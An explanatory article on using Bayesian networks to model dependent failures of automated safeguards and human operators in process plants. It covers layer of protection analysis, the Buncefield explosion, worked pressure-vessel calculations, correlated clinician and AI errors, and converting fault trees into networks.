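# Bayesian Networks for Human-AI Reliability: How AI Failures and Human Errors Depend on Each Other

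## What does a Bayesian network of human and AI failures represent?

A Bayesian network is a graph without loops. Its nodes stand for uncertain events, and its arrows show which other events each event's probability depends on. Safety engineers use these networks to estimate how often an automatic system and its human supervisor will both fail on the same occasion. Multiplying the two failure probabilities often gives the wrong answer, because the person and the machine tend to share instruments and power supplies, and the person relies on the machine.

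For example, a chemical plant might have a pressure vessel with one pressure sensor. An automatic monitor takes the sensor's signal and sounds an alarm when the pressure passes a limit. An operator in the control room reads the same sensor on a display, listens for the alarm, and opens a relief valve if the pressure is too high. When the pressure passes the limit, the sensor may fail to register the rise (event S), the monitor may fail to sound the alarm (M), and the operator may fail to open the valve in time (O).

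The network for this situation has three nodes and three arrows. One arrow runs from S to M because the monitor has no other source of information about the pressure. Another runs from S to O because the operator looks at the display, and the third runs from M to O because the operator also waits for the alarm. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, so M's only parent is S, and O's parents are S and M. Each node has a conditional probability table (CPT), which gives the probability of each of the node's states for every combination of its parents' states. The operator's table has four rows, each for a different working situation.

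| Sensor | Monitor | What the operator faces |
|---|---|---|
| registers the rise | sounds the alarm | display and alarm agree |
| registers the rise | stays silent | the display is right, but nothing draws attention to it |
| misses the rise | sounds the alarm | the alarm contradicts a normal-looking display (some monitors can detect a frozen signal) |
| misses the rise | stays silent | no sign of trouble at all |

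Experts usually supply the numbers for such a table. Even without numbers, the rows show that the operator's chance of failing has four different values, and that the last is likely to be much higher than the first.

### The joint probability and the missing arrows

The tables combine into one formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(S, M, O) = P(S) × P(M | S) × P(O | S, M)

The left side is the probability that all three fail together. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, give the general rule that the probability of any complete combination of events is the product of every node's probability given its parents. To find the probability that the monitor and the operator both fail, an analyst adds two such products, one for a failed sensor and one for a working sensor.

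With all three arrows in place, the formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three events. The analyst adds an assumption by leaving out an arrow. If the operator cannot hear the alarm, for example, the arrow from M to O disappears and the last factor becomes P(O | S). The monitor and the operator are then conditionally independent given the sensor. This means that for an analyst who already knows whether the sensor works, learning whether the monitor failed does not change the probability that the operator fails. But a dead sensor disables both, so if nobody has checked the sensor, a silent alarm still makes operator failure more likely. The formula becomes P(S) × P(M) × P(O), the multiplication engineers use for separate safeguards, only if the analyst also removes the arrows out of S.

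Research on people who work with machine-learning classifiers uses the same idea. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), an assumption of this kind corresponds to an idealised setting where neither the human nor the algorithm sees the other's output while forming a judgement. A proof in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) assumes that once the true answer is known, whether the human got it right carries no information about whether the model will err. The paper defends this assumption for easy cases, where human mistakes are sparse and close to random noise, but concedes that it fails if person and model share systematic weaknesses, such as on particular subpopulations or visual artefacts. The vessel meets neither condition, because the operator hears the machine's output before acting and the operator and machine depend on the same instrument.

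Missing arrows also keep the model small. Thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion joint combinations, too many for anyone to assign a probability to each. Pearl and Russell note that if the number of parents per node stays bounded, the number of probabilities a network needs grows only in proportion to its size. But an analyst who leaves out an arrow to save work is also claiming that, in the plant, neither event directly depends on the other.

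### Reasoning with and against the arrows

An analyst can enter evidence at any node. If a technician finds the sensor stuck, the analyst sets S to "failed" and works forward: a silent alarm becomes more probable, and so does a missed valve. Pearl and Russell call this prediction. After an incident the question usually runs the other way. An investigator knows that the operator did not open the valve and wants to know whether the sensor had failed. Bayes' rule gives the answer as

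P(S | O) = P(S, O) / P(O)

where both terms on the right come from adding up products of the kind above. This is abduction, reasoning from an effect to its likely causes. An investigation that stops at "operator error" throws this information away, since a missed action is itself evidence of a bad instrument.

Another pattern appears when one effect has two possible causes. A fourth node, L, can represent a fault in the monitor's own electronics, with an arrow into M. When the alarm stays silent, S and L both become more probable. If a test then finds the sensor dead, L becomes less probable again, even though the sensor and the electronics have no connection with each other. Pearl and Russell call this explaining away. In their example, the pavement is wet, and rain becomes less likely once someone sees that the sprinkler is on.

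### Does an arrow stand for a cause?

The arrows in a Bayesian network do not have to represent causes, though it is natural to read them that way in the vessel, where they follow the physical order of events. Pearl and Russell compare a graph with an arrow from fire to smoke and one with the arrow reversed. Either can represent any joint distribution of the two events, but only the first is a causal network, because only the first correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes.

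The difference matters for alarms. An operator who notices that the alarm has stayed silent during a pressure rise has a reason to suspect the sensor, unless they know that a maintenance crew switched the alarm off. To model the crew's action, the analyst deletes the arrow from S to M, fixes M at "silent" and leaves the other tables unchanged, which gives P(S) × P(O | S, M = silent). The sensor keeps its original failure probability, but the missing alarm still makes operator error more likely.

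Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, argues that the arrows of a purely probabilistic graph have no intrinsic meaning and compares them to the construction lines in an architect's plan. The graph encodes only a set of conditional independences, and different graphs can encode the same set. For example, a chain from S through M to O, the same chain reversed, and a graph with arrows from M to both S and O all encode only that S and O are independent given M. Incident records that support this independence therefore cannot be used to tell the three graphs apart. Dawid proposes adding nodes that represent interventions, so that any causal claim is explicit and needs its own justification.

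Whether the arrows need to represent causes depends on how the network is used. Associations are enough to estimate how often a plant's safeguards currently fail together, but estimating how much a second sensor or better training would reduce failures requires causal arrows. Suppose plants with poor training records have more operator errors only because understaffing causes both. A network with an arrow from training to error could fit the data perfectly and still wrongly predict that extra training would reduce errors.

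### Failure terms for machines and people

The example shows the monitor as a single box, but an automatic safeguard is a chain of parts. A sensor takes a measurement, communication links carry the signal, a logic solver turns readings into commands, and an actuator moves something physical, often a valve. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes a similar chain in a safety instrumented system (SIS), the separate automatic system that brings a plant to a safe state when a limit is passed. Its sensors and logic detect the danger, and valves or similar devices then make the plant safe. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, adds systematic failures that can disable the chain from outside any one part, including power outages, network faults and poor system integration. An AI failure, in the broad sense used in this literature, is a wrong, missing or late output or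 action anywhere in this chain.

The usual measure for a safeguard that is idle most of the time is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. HSE's *Control systems* guidance uses PFD for systems with at most about one demand a year. The vessel's alarm is such a system, and its PFD is the chance that it stays silent when the pressure rises. This figure covers both sensor failures and faults elsewhere in the chain, but a sensor failure will usually affect the operator too. When several components fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common cause failure, and it appears in the network as one parent with arrows to several children.

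The human counterpart of the PFD is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. In IDHEAS-ECA, a method for analysing human error in nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats the HEP as the probability of a human failure event. That probability depends on 20 performance influencing factors (PIFs), such as stress, training and display quality.

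A human failure event is a human error that matters to the accident under study. Leaving the vessel without relief until it ruptures is a human failure event, while misreading the display and correcting the mistake in time is just an error. However, Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, found that the established methods leave the definition to the analyst, so the term covers a single failed task in one study and a whole failed objective in another. They propose to reserve it for the failed objective. The definition determines what the node O means in a network, and a probability measured for a single task does not belong in a node that stands for an objective.

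### What "AI" covers

Much of the evidence on human and AI failure in industrial plants concerns machines that most people would call automation. Wen uses an ISO/IEC definition of AI as an engineered system's capability to acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills, and concludes that it covers ordinary plant control, alarm and emergency shutdown systems. Wen divides AI into three types. Type A, automation with conventional control logic, dominates the process industries and is the only type Wen models. Type B covers data-driven controllers, including those based on machine learning. Wen regards these controllers as still being tested, because they are hard to inspect and the industry demands high reliability. Type C would allow two-way collaboration with people, understanding their actions and responding correctly.

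A network built for fixed-logic automation needs changes before it can represent a learned controller. Fixed logic mostly fails when a part breaks or when its designers overlooked a situation. A learned controller can give a wrong output even when every component works, if its inputs are unlike its training data. The failure rate of a valve or circuit board can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

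Wen also ranks the ways in which people and control systems divide the work.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual control | the person controls everything |
| 1 | Assisted cooperation | the system runs a structured program; the person monitors and can intervene at any time |
| 2 | Responsive collaboration | the system learns from changes in its environment; the person intervenes only for safety |
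| 3 | Mutual collaboration | the system can do every task and interacts correctly with people |

Wen places current practice at level 1, on the way to level 2. At level 1 the control system acts first and the person steps in after it fails, which matches the arrow from M to O. At level 3 the two would influence each other, but a graph without loops cannot have arrows in both directions between the same two nodes. Dynamic Bayesian networks, which Pearl and Russell also describe, avoid this problem by copying the variables for each time step, so an arrow can run from the operator's action at one moment to the machine's state at the next.

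Wen's scheme predates the spread of language-model assistants and has no obvious place for them. Such an assistant converses like type C but may have no control over the plant, so its mistakes take effect only when a person accepts them. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), an AI assistant audits a human's search for hazards, and the pair fails only when both miss the same hazard. This helps only if their errors are weakly correlated. In a network, the assistant would need an arrow into the operator's node, and often one coming back, since an operator's badly framed question can cause a bad answer. AI can also monitor the operator. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that uses wearable devices and interface data to detect signs of fatigue or overload.

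### Where the method came from

Human reliability analysis, the study of how often people fail at safety-critical tasks, developed in the nuclear power industry. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study, WASH-1400, included operator errors in its accident calculations. According to Paglioni and colleagues, this study led to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which made human reliability analysis a distinct field. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to operator error and unclear control panel signals, drew much wider attention to human error.

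Engineers of that period described hardware with fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into component failures through AND and OR gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if every component below it has failed. Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006) explain in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* that a Bayesian network generalises the fault tree by replacing the gates with conditional probabilities. An AND gate is then a CPT that contains only zeros and ones. Gates rarely describe people well, because an operator with a silent alarm and a correct display will sometimes notice the pressure and sometimes not.

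Researchers developed Bayesian networks in the late 1970s to model how readers combine expectations with what is on the page, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl was using the name by 1985, in *Bayesian Networks*. Analysts of human error adopted the networks because they had little data and relied heavily on judgement. *Bayesian belief networks for human reliability analysis* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2015) reviews this work and sorts the applications into five groups: organisational factors, relationships among the factors that influence failure, extensions of older methods, dependence between human failure events, and situation awareness. Some recent work starts from recorded behaviour. *InSight-R* (2025), for example, maps operators' logged errors onto a network.

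None of the five groups covers machine failure. Wen objected in 2023 that researchers still usually studied human error probabilities separately from AI failure. Wen's network puts both in one graph, representing AI failure through faults in sensors, logic solvers, actuators and supporting systems, and human error through fifteen performance influencing factors.

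## What goes wrong when protection layers are treated as independent?

The process industries usually judge whether a plant has enough safeguards by multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities. This method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), came out of work in the 1990s by Dow, several other companies and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* (2015) calls it the industry's dominant risk analysis technique of the previous ten years. LOPA deals with conventional automation and its operators, but some recent arguments about AI assistants use the same multiplication.

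### How the calculation works

A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence by itself. An analyst picks one accident, such as a petrol tank overflowing and exploding, and lists the initiating events that could start it. For each one, the analyst calculates:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × enabling conditions × conditional modifiers × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

An enabling condition must hold for the initiating event to do any harm, as when a sticking level gauge matters only while the tank is filling. A conditional modifier is a circumstance unrelated to the safeguards, such as air calm enough for a vapour cloud to build up. Each probability of failure on demand (PFD) belongs to one layer. The analyst adds up the results for all the initiating events and compares the total with a tolerable frequency. If the total is too high, the analyst divides the tolerable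 frequency by the total to find the PFD that an extra safety instrumented system would need.

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an invented depot where ships fill a petrol tank 50 times a year. The numbers resemble those in studies that companies submit to HSE. Two of the five initiating events look like this:

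| Factor | Level gauge sticks or reads low | Staff line up the wrong tank |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event frequency | 0.1 a year | 0.25 a year |
| Share of the year when a tank is filling | 0.137 | 1 |
| Delayed ignition of the vapour cloud | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| People in the danger area | 1 | 1 |
| Calm weather | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| High-level alarm and control room operator fail | 1 | 0.1 |
| Field operator's level check fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
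| Automatic high-level trip fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explosions per million years | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The analyst calculates the yearly rate of human error by multiplying the chance of error per attempt by the number of attempts a year, here 0.005 × 50 = 0.25. Equipment failure rates cover the whole year, so the analyst multiplies them by 13.7%, the share of the year in which a tank is filling. Together, the five initiating events give about 22 explosions per million years. Chambers sets the target at 0.1 per million years, and meeting it would take another safety system with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.0046.

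The alarm takes its signal from the level gauge. If a stuck gauge starts the accident, the alarm cannot sound, so Chambers gives it no credit and enters 1 as its probability of failure. An analyst who entered the usual 0.1 would make accidents from that cause look ten times rarer than they are.

The value 0.1 appears so often partly because the international standard IEC 61511 lets an analyst claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from the basic process control system, the equipment and people that run the plant in normal operation. Analysts therefore assign an ordinary control loop a failure probability of 0.1, and they need a separate system built to the standard to claim 0.01. HSE also gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on demand.

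Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, set conditions for giving the operator a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. The operator needs a written response guide, regular practice and normally at least 20 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act, although some companies accept 10 or even 5 minutes for actions inside a control room. The equipment can also fail. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the sensor, logic solver, display and valve contribute 0.045 to an alarm layer's PFD with ordinary control hardware and 0.024 with safety-rated hardware, so even a perfect operator could not bring the layer's PFD down to 0.01.

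### The tests for independence

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if each layer's chance of failing stays the same when the others have failed. IEC 61511 sets four tests for a layer. The layer must address one specific hazardous event, be independent of the other layers, do its job dependably, and allow audits that confirm this. *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies* (McLeod, 2016) compares this list with the three tests in British guidance for fuel depots and the seven from the CCPS, and independence is on every list.

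A layer must also be complete, meaning that it can detect the problem, decide what to do and act. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes mistakes in the LOPA studies that British fuel depots submitted after the 2005 Buncefield explosion. Many claimed an "independent alarm" that consisted of a level detector and a sounder, with no mention of who would respond or how that person would stop the flow.

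It is harder to make people independent of each other than equipment. Teaching slides from Purdue University give the basic rule: "Don't take credit for the operator more than once". Bridges and Clark go further and rule out everyone in a workgroup as a protection layer, including the supervisor, if one member makes the mistake that starts the accident. They usually rule out maintenance staff too, because colleagues who trust each other check each other less carefully. They allow exceptions when enough time or distance separates the mistake from the protective action, or when a missed alarm keeps repeating.

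Chambers and Pearson describe a depot study that treated two operators' checks as independent. One operator read a tank's level from the gauge, and another confirmed it by dipping the tank. The study gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. HSE's specialists regard 0.001 as very low even for one operator, and the British guidance warns that a second check may barely reduce the error probability. If the second operator accepted half of the first one's mistakes, the pair would fail with probability 0.0005, which is 500 times the study's figure. McLeod adds that separate people can still share causes of failure, such as a bonus scheme that rewards delivery even when staff have cut corners.

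The same problem can arise when one layer is a person and another is a machine. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, lists three situations in which HSE would refuse credit for an operator's response: the operator relies on the control system's sensor and alarm, uses another layer's valve to stop the process, or has other demands on their time.

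By this standard, Chambers's own tank example from 2020 underestimates the risk. The field operator stops the flow by triggering the automatic trip, but the calculation treats the operator's check and the trip as independent, each with a 0.1 probability of failure. If the trip's valve causes half of the trip's failures, the two safeguards would fail together at least 5% of the time, compared with 1% in the calculation.

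### Buncefield

The explosion at Buncefield followed the same pattern as the pressure vessel with one sensor. *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's regulator of major hazard sites, the COMAH Competent Authority, reports that a petrol tank's automatic gauge stopped registering the rising level at 03:05 on 11 December 2005. The gauge fed three alarms, none of which sounded. Control room staff relied on alarms, so the supervisor had no warning either. In the network, the gauge is S, the alarms are M and the supervisor is O.

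The tank also had a separate high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline valves, but it did not work because its installers had not fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol had begun to overflow by 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour cloud exploded and injured over 40 people. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since August of that year, and both the alarms and the supervisor depended on it.

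### The pressure vessel in numbers

In the vessel example, the monitor only sounds an alarm, so the vessel is in danger whenever the operator fails. Suppose the monitor's signal also shuts off the feed, making the monitor a protection layer of its own. The vessel then ruptures only if both the monitor and the operator fail.

The following probabilities are invented for illustration. When the pressure rises, the sensor fails to register it with probability 0.01. The monitor misses the rise with probability 0.01 if the sensor works and 0.99 if it has failed. The table adds the operator's chance of missing it in each situation.

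| Sensor | Monitor | Probability of this situation | Operator misses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | alerts | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 | 0.05 | 0.0490 |
| works | silent | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| failed | alerts | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| failed | silent | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 0.80 | 0.0079 |

The monitor is silent in two rows, so its failure probability is 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.0198. The operator's failure probability is the sum of the last column, 0.060. The probability that both fail is the sum of the last column over the two rows with a silent monitor, 0.0030 + 0.0079 = 0.0109, or about one pressure rise in 92.

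An analyst who treats the monitor and the operator as independent multiplies 0.0198 by 0.060 and gets 0.0012, or about one in 840. The true figure is about nine times as high. Both calculations use the same failure rates, so the whole difference comes from dependence. The operator misses 6% of all pressure rises, but 55% of those the monitor misses.

The size of the gap depends on the numbers in the operator's table. If the operator missed 60% instead of 80% of the cases with a dead sensor and a silent monitor, the true figure would be nearly eight times the product.

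LOPA's standard values would have given 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is close to the right answer only by luck. They overstate how often each safeguard fails, and here that error roughly cancels the error from ignoring dependence. Replacing them with measured rates while still assuming independence would make the result worse, although measured rates are normally an improvement.

Measured rates are also a poor guide to the dangerous cases. In this example, 82% of the operator's misses happen when the sensor and monitor are both working, because they nearly always are. Drills have the same bias. Bridges and Clark report 98 alarm drills at three chemical sites in which no operator failed. In each drill, someone handed the operator a card naming the alarm, and the test measured whether the operator then did the right thing in time. These drills are evidence about the 0.05 in the table's first row,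 except for the part that comes from not noticing the alarm. They provide no evidence about the 0.30 or the 0.80, which determine the risk of a double failure.

### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

An investigator can also run the network backwards, from failures to their likely causes. The sensor has a 1% chance of failing to register a pressure rise. That chance becomes 13% if we know only that the operator missed the rise, 50% if we know only that the monitor was silent, and 73% (0.0079 / 0.0109) if both failed. An investigator should therefore test the sensor before blaming the person or the alarm. In the other 27% of double failures, the display was right, but the alarm was silent and the operator did not notice the pressure. If the layers were independent, the operator's mistake would provide no information about the equipment.

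The network can also compare remedies, provided its arrows represent causes. Training that ends the operator's reliance on the alarm would lower the 0.30 in the table to 0.05, because a silent monitor would no longer matter when the display is right. The 0.80 would stay, because the display is still wrong when the sensor is dead. Giving the operator a separate pressure reading would lower the 0.80 to 0.30, because a dead sensor would no longer mislead the operator. A third remedy is better electronics for the monitor, so that it misses only 0.001 of pressure rises when the sensor works.

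| Change | Both fail, from the network | Both fail, from multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0109 | 0.0012 |
| operator no longer relies on the monitor | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| separate reading for the operator | 0.0059 | 0.0011 |
| both of these | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| better monitor electronics | 0.0082 | 0.0006 |

The separate reading nearly halves the risk. This assumes that the second instrument never fails, but a 1% failure rate would raise the risk only to 0.0060. Multiplying the layers' failure rates hides almost all of this benefit and makes better electronics look like the best purchase, because they halve the monitor's own failure rate. In the Bayesian network, better electronics cut the risk by only a quarter, because even a monitor with perfect electronics depends on the sensor.

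The two changes for the operator do far more together than separately. With either one alone, the operator still depends on the monitor or on its sensor. With both, the operator misses 5% of pressure rises whatever the monitor does, so the two safeguards are independent and multiplying their miss rates gives the right answer.

### Corrections within conventional analysis

A strict analyst avoids the optimistic error by not crediting one of the safeguards. Crediting only the monitor gives 0.0198 for the vessel, almost twice the true figure. This overestimate is safe but may be expensive, because the plant then has to pay for protection it partly has already.

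Several studies examine layers that are only partly independent. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) considers layers that are "almost" independent but share a power supply or cooling water, a component, or a location that one fire could destroy. It uses fault trees to calculate how much protection is lost through sharing. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* separates dependent layers, which share a component, from pseudo-independent ones, which are separate but can fail from a common cause. Engineers often represent such a cause with a single fraction, the beta factor. The study models a long-distance gas pipeline with an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree describes each safeguard, and solving the trees together keeps the analyst from counting a shared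 part twice.

Fault trees handle shared hardware well, but their all-or-nothing gates are less suited to people. In a fault tree for the vessel, a dead sensor would always disable both the monitor and the operator. Otherwise the operator's miss rate would be 0.05, because the tree has no arrow for reliance. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0105, very close to the network's 0.0109. This is because two errors nearly cancel, as the tree leaves out both the chance that the operator notices the problem despite the dead sensor and the operator's reliance on the alarm. The errors no longer cancel when the analyst tests a remedy. In the tree, a separate reading would reduce double failures to about 0.001, but the network gives 0.0059.

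Mott, Kivistik and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing conditional probabilities and statistical independence in layers of protection analysis*, use an event tree in which each safeguard's probability of failure depends on what the earlier ones did. They compare this with assuming independence in three cases, one with an alarm and an operator and two with chemical reactors that have more layers. *Quantifying the Conditional Dependencies between Layers of Protections in Event Tree Analysis* (2021), a conference version of the work, adds that they drew the reactor cases' input probabilities at random many times to check that the result did not depend on particular values. In most scenarios, assuming independence underestimated the probability of disaster. It can also overestimate it, for example if operators watch the display more closely when they know that an alarm is out of service.

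For the vessel, this method needs one new number, the operator's 55% chance of failing after a silent alarm. Multiplying 0.0198 by 0.55 gives 0.0109. An analyst who can estimate that 55% and only needs today's risk does not need a network. But the 55% averages over cases with a dead sensor and cases with a working one, and the proportions change with the equipment. If the plant fits a sensor that fails a tenth as often, the operator's chance of failing after a silent alarm drops to 35%. The network then gives a probability of 0.0038 for a double failure, while an event tree that keeps the old 55% gives 0.0060.

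In *Analysis of Independent Protection Layers and Safety Instrumented System*, Unnikrishnan, Shrihari and Siddiqui convert a LOPA for an oil and gas separator into a Bayesian network. Their example also shows that a network can still hide a dependence. They first reproduce an ordinary LOPA spreadsheet, which gives two dependent pressure control valves a combined failure probability of 0.1. They then add a fire that could disable both the control valves and the emergency shutdown valve. The accident probability rises only from 0.0012 to 0.0013, a change they call very minor.

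However, their accident probability leaves out the shutdown valve's protection because it is used to decide how reliable that valve must be. The fire has a much larger effect on the complete set of safeguards. They assume a 2% chance of fire and an 80% chance that a fire disables both kinds of valve, so all of them fail together with a probability of at least 0.016. Multiplying 0.1 by the shutdown valve's PFD of 0.0008 gives 0.00008, which is 200 times lower.

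### The same assumption in human-AI benchmarking

In 2026, the independence assumption reappeared in a debate about AI assistants that look for laboratory hazards. Current models had been called unsafe to deploy because none passed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards on a safety benchmark. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* replies that a model should be judged by what it adds to a person's own checking. It calculates that if a researcher finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, both miss the same hazard 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the time. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and finds only half, the figure is 15%.

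The argument against judging the AI in isolation is sound, but the two miss rates alone don't establish the 6% joint miss rate. They allow any joint rate from 0 to 20%. The 6% is correct only if the AI misses 30% of the hazards that the person overlooks. If some hazards are hard for everyone to spot, and the AI misses 60% of the hazards that the person overlooks, the joint rate doubles to 12%.

The person also has to act on every correct warning and search as carefully as before. The paper names weakly correlated errors and the person's willingness to follow the AI's prompts as conditions, and it calls uncritical deference to wrong AI outputs the most dangerous situation. But its calculation includes none of this, and it has no data on how often people and models miss the same hazards. The clinical evidence it cites is also less favourable than its table. Diagnostic errors fell from 22% to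 12% when doctors had AI support, a 45% reduction. For the 6% to hold, the AI would have to remove 70% of the errors.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* publishes counts that allow a more direct test. They come from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The clinicians could not have relied on the AI for their first diagnosis, so any excess of shared errors at that stage must come from something else, such as cases that are hard for both clinicians and the AI.

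In one study with error rates close to the 20% and 30% in the laboratory example, 21 endoscopists assessed 504 video clips of bowel lesions with the help of a real AI tool. On their own, the endoscopists were wrong in 23% of judgements, and the AI was wrong in 27%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong 6.3% of the time, but both were wrong 13.0% of the time. The endoscopists' final decisions were wrong 19.8% of the time.

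Across the seven studies, the clinician and the AI were both wrong between 1.03 and 2.4 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Five studies used a simulated AI, so their overlap may partly reflect how the researchers constructed its errors. The other real system, which detected spinal fractures on X-rays, had the lowest ratio, 1.03, but that figure comes from only 288 judgements by seven orthopaedists. The overlap in initial errors therefore varies a lot between tasks, and an analyst has to measure it for each one.

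The final decisions were wrong in 12% to 34% of cases, 2.5 to 5 times the product of the two error rates. This gap is larger because the final decision can be wrong even when the person or the AI is right. In the bowel study, the endoscopists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 540 times, and kept their own wrong diagnosis despite correct advice 251 times. A laboratory could avoid errors of the second kind by acting on every warning, but it would then have to respond to all the false ones. Its miss rate would be the share of hazards that both the person and the AI overlook. To estimate that share, the laboratory would need to record the person's and the AI's findings on the same hazards.

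## How are failures of sensors, logic, actuators and communications modelled?

So far the vessel's monitor has been a single node with one miss rate for each state of its sensor. An analyst who wants to estimate that rate, or decide which part to replace, has to model the monitor's parts. Many plants already have a fault tree of these parts. According to Kabir and Papadopoulos (2019), in *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets in Safety, Reliability, and Risk Assessments*, engineers convert fault trees into Bayesian networks more often than any other kind of safety model. Most of the available failure data concern conventional automation. Software and learned components need different treatment because they do not wear out.

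### Converting a fault tree

*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013), which dates from 1999, gives the rules for converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each basic event in the tree, such as the failure of a sounder, becomes a root node, which has no parents. Its probability table needs only the part's failure probability. Each gate becomes a node whose parents are the gate's inputs, and its table contains only zeros and ones.

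| Part A | Part B | Chance of failure with an OR gate | Chance of failure with an AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0 | 0 |
| works | failed | 1 | 0 |
| failed | works | 1 | 0 |
| failed | failed | 1 | 1 |

An OR gate describes parts that must all work. The vessel's alarm needs a communication link, a logic solver and a sounder. If these fail with probabilities of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.007, the alarm's electronics fail with probability 1 − 0.998 × 0.999 × 0.993 = 0.010, the figure used for the monitor in the earlier calculations. An AND gate describes backups. If the plant adds a second sounder that fails independently, both sounders fail with probability 0.007 × 0.007 = 0.00005, and the electronics' failure probability drops to 0.003.

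A part that appears in several branches of a fault tree gets only one node in the network, with an arrow to everything that depends on it.

Portinale and Bobbio apply the rules to a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that often serves as the logic solver. It has three channels, each with an input unit, a processor and an output unit, and a voter that follows the majority of the channels. Two power supplies back each other up. The voter is the only part whose failure alone stops the system. The system has a 0.22 probability of failing over 400,000 hours (about 46 years) without repair.

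The network and the fault tree both give that figure. The network becomes more useful when the system has failed and someone has to find the broken part. Before the failure, an input unit is slightly more likely to be broken than an output unit (0.106 against 0.093). After the failure, the output unit is more likely to be broken (0.204 against 0.172), because each processor also receives the other channels' inputs and can outvote a bad one. The processors remain the most likely to be broken, at 0.384 each. Fault tree software could calculate these probabilities, but Portinale and Bobbio note that it usually doesn't report them.

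### What the network can add

Kabir and Papadopoulos list the usual simplifications in classical methods such as fault trees: parts fail independently, are either working or failed, and are not repaired. A Bayesian network converted from one of these models starts with the same assumptions, which the analyst can relax by changing the probability tables or adding arrows.

An analyst can replace the table's zeros and ones with probabilities. Suppose the controller can borrow a third power supply that other systems also use, and that it is free 30% of the time. When both of the controller's own supplies are down, the chance of system failure is then 0.7 instead of 1. Portinale and Bobbio also replace a zero in the table with 0.0001 to cover causes the analyst has not thought of. The states of the components can determine the state of the system much less strictly than this. In an example by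 Wilson and colleagues, the system works only 90% of the time when all three of its components work, and between 30% and 50% of the time when one of them has failed.

A node can also have more than two states. A relief valve that sticks open wastes product, but one that sticks closed lets the vessel rupture. In a fault tree, these are two separate events, and the analyst needs a non-standard gate to rule out both happening at once. In a network, the valve is one node with the states "works", "stuck open" and "stuck closed".

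The most important addition for modelling shared failures is an arrow from one cause to several parts. Portinale and Bobbio consider a power supply that fails by sending too high a voltage, which destroys each of three processors with a probability of two thirds. The chance that at least two processors fail, which is enough to stop the system, is then 20/27, or about 74%. A fault tree that treats the processors as independent does not account for this shared cause.

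However, their table for this example wrongly makes every processor fail for certain if either supply goes dead, although the controller has two supplies so that it can survive the loss of one. They fill the table using a relative of the noisy-OR tables common in expert work, which treats each parent as a separate cause of failure and so cannot represent a backup. To represent one, an analyst would have to write out the full table.

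### How the parts fail, and who notices

A failure's effect on the person in charge depends on whether the failure is evident when it happens. The table sorts typical failures this way, although the equipment's self-checks can change which column a failure belongs in.

| Part | Usually announces itself | Usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | no signal, or an impossible reading | reading frozen at a normal value, slow drift |
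| Input and output connections | broken wire | distorted voltage that becomes a believable wrong number |
| Logic solver | complete stop | late or wrong command from an overheated processor or faulty memory |
| Communications | lost link | delayed or out-of-date data |
| Power | dead main supply | dead backup supply while the main one works |
| Actuator | valve that moves without a command | valve stuck in its normal position |

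Luo, Guo and colleagues describe many of these faults on crewless ships in *Reliability Modeling of Fault Propagation in Software-Hardware Coupled Intelligent Ship Systems*. They also describe software damaging hardware, as when decision software misjudges the heading and keeps sending rudder commands until the rudder's motor burns out.

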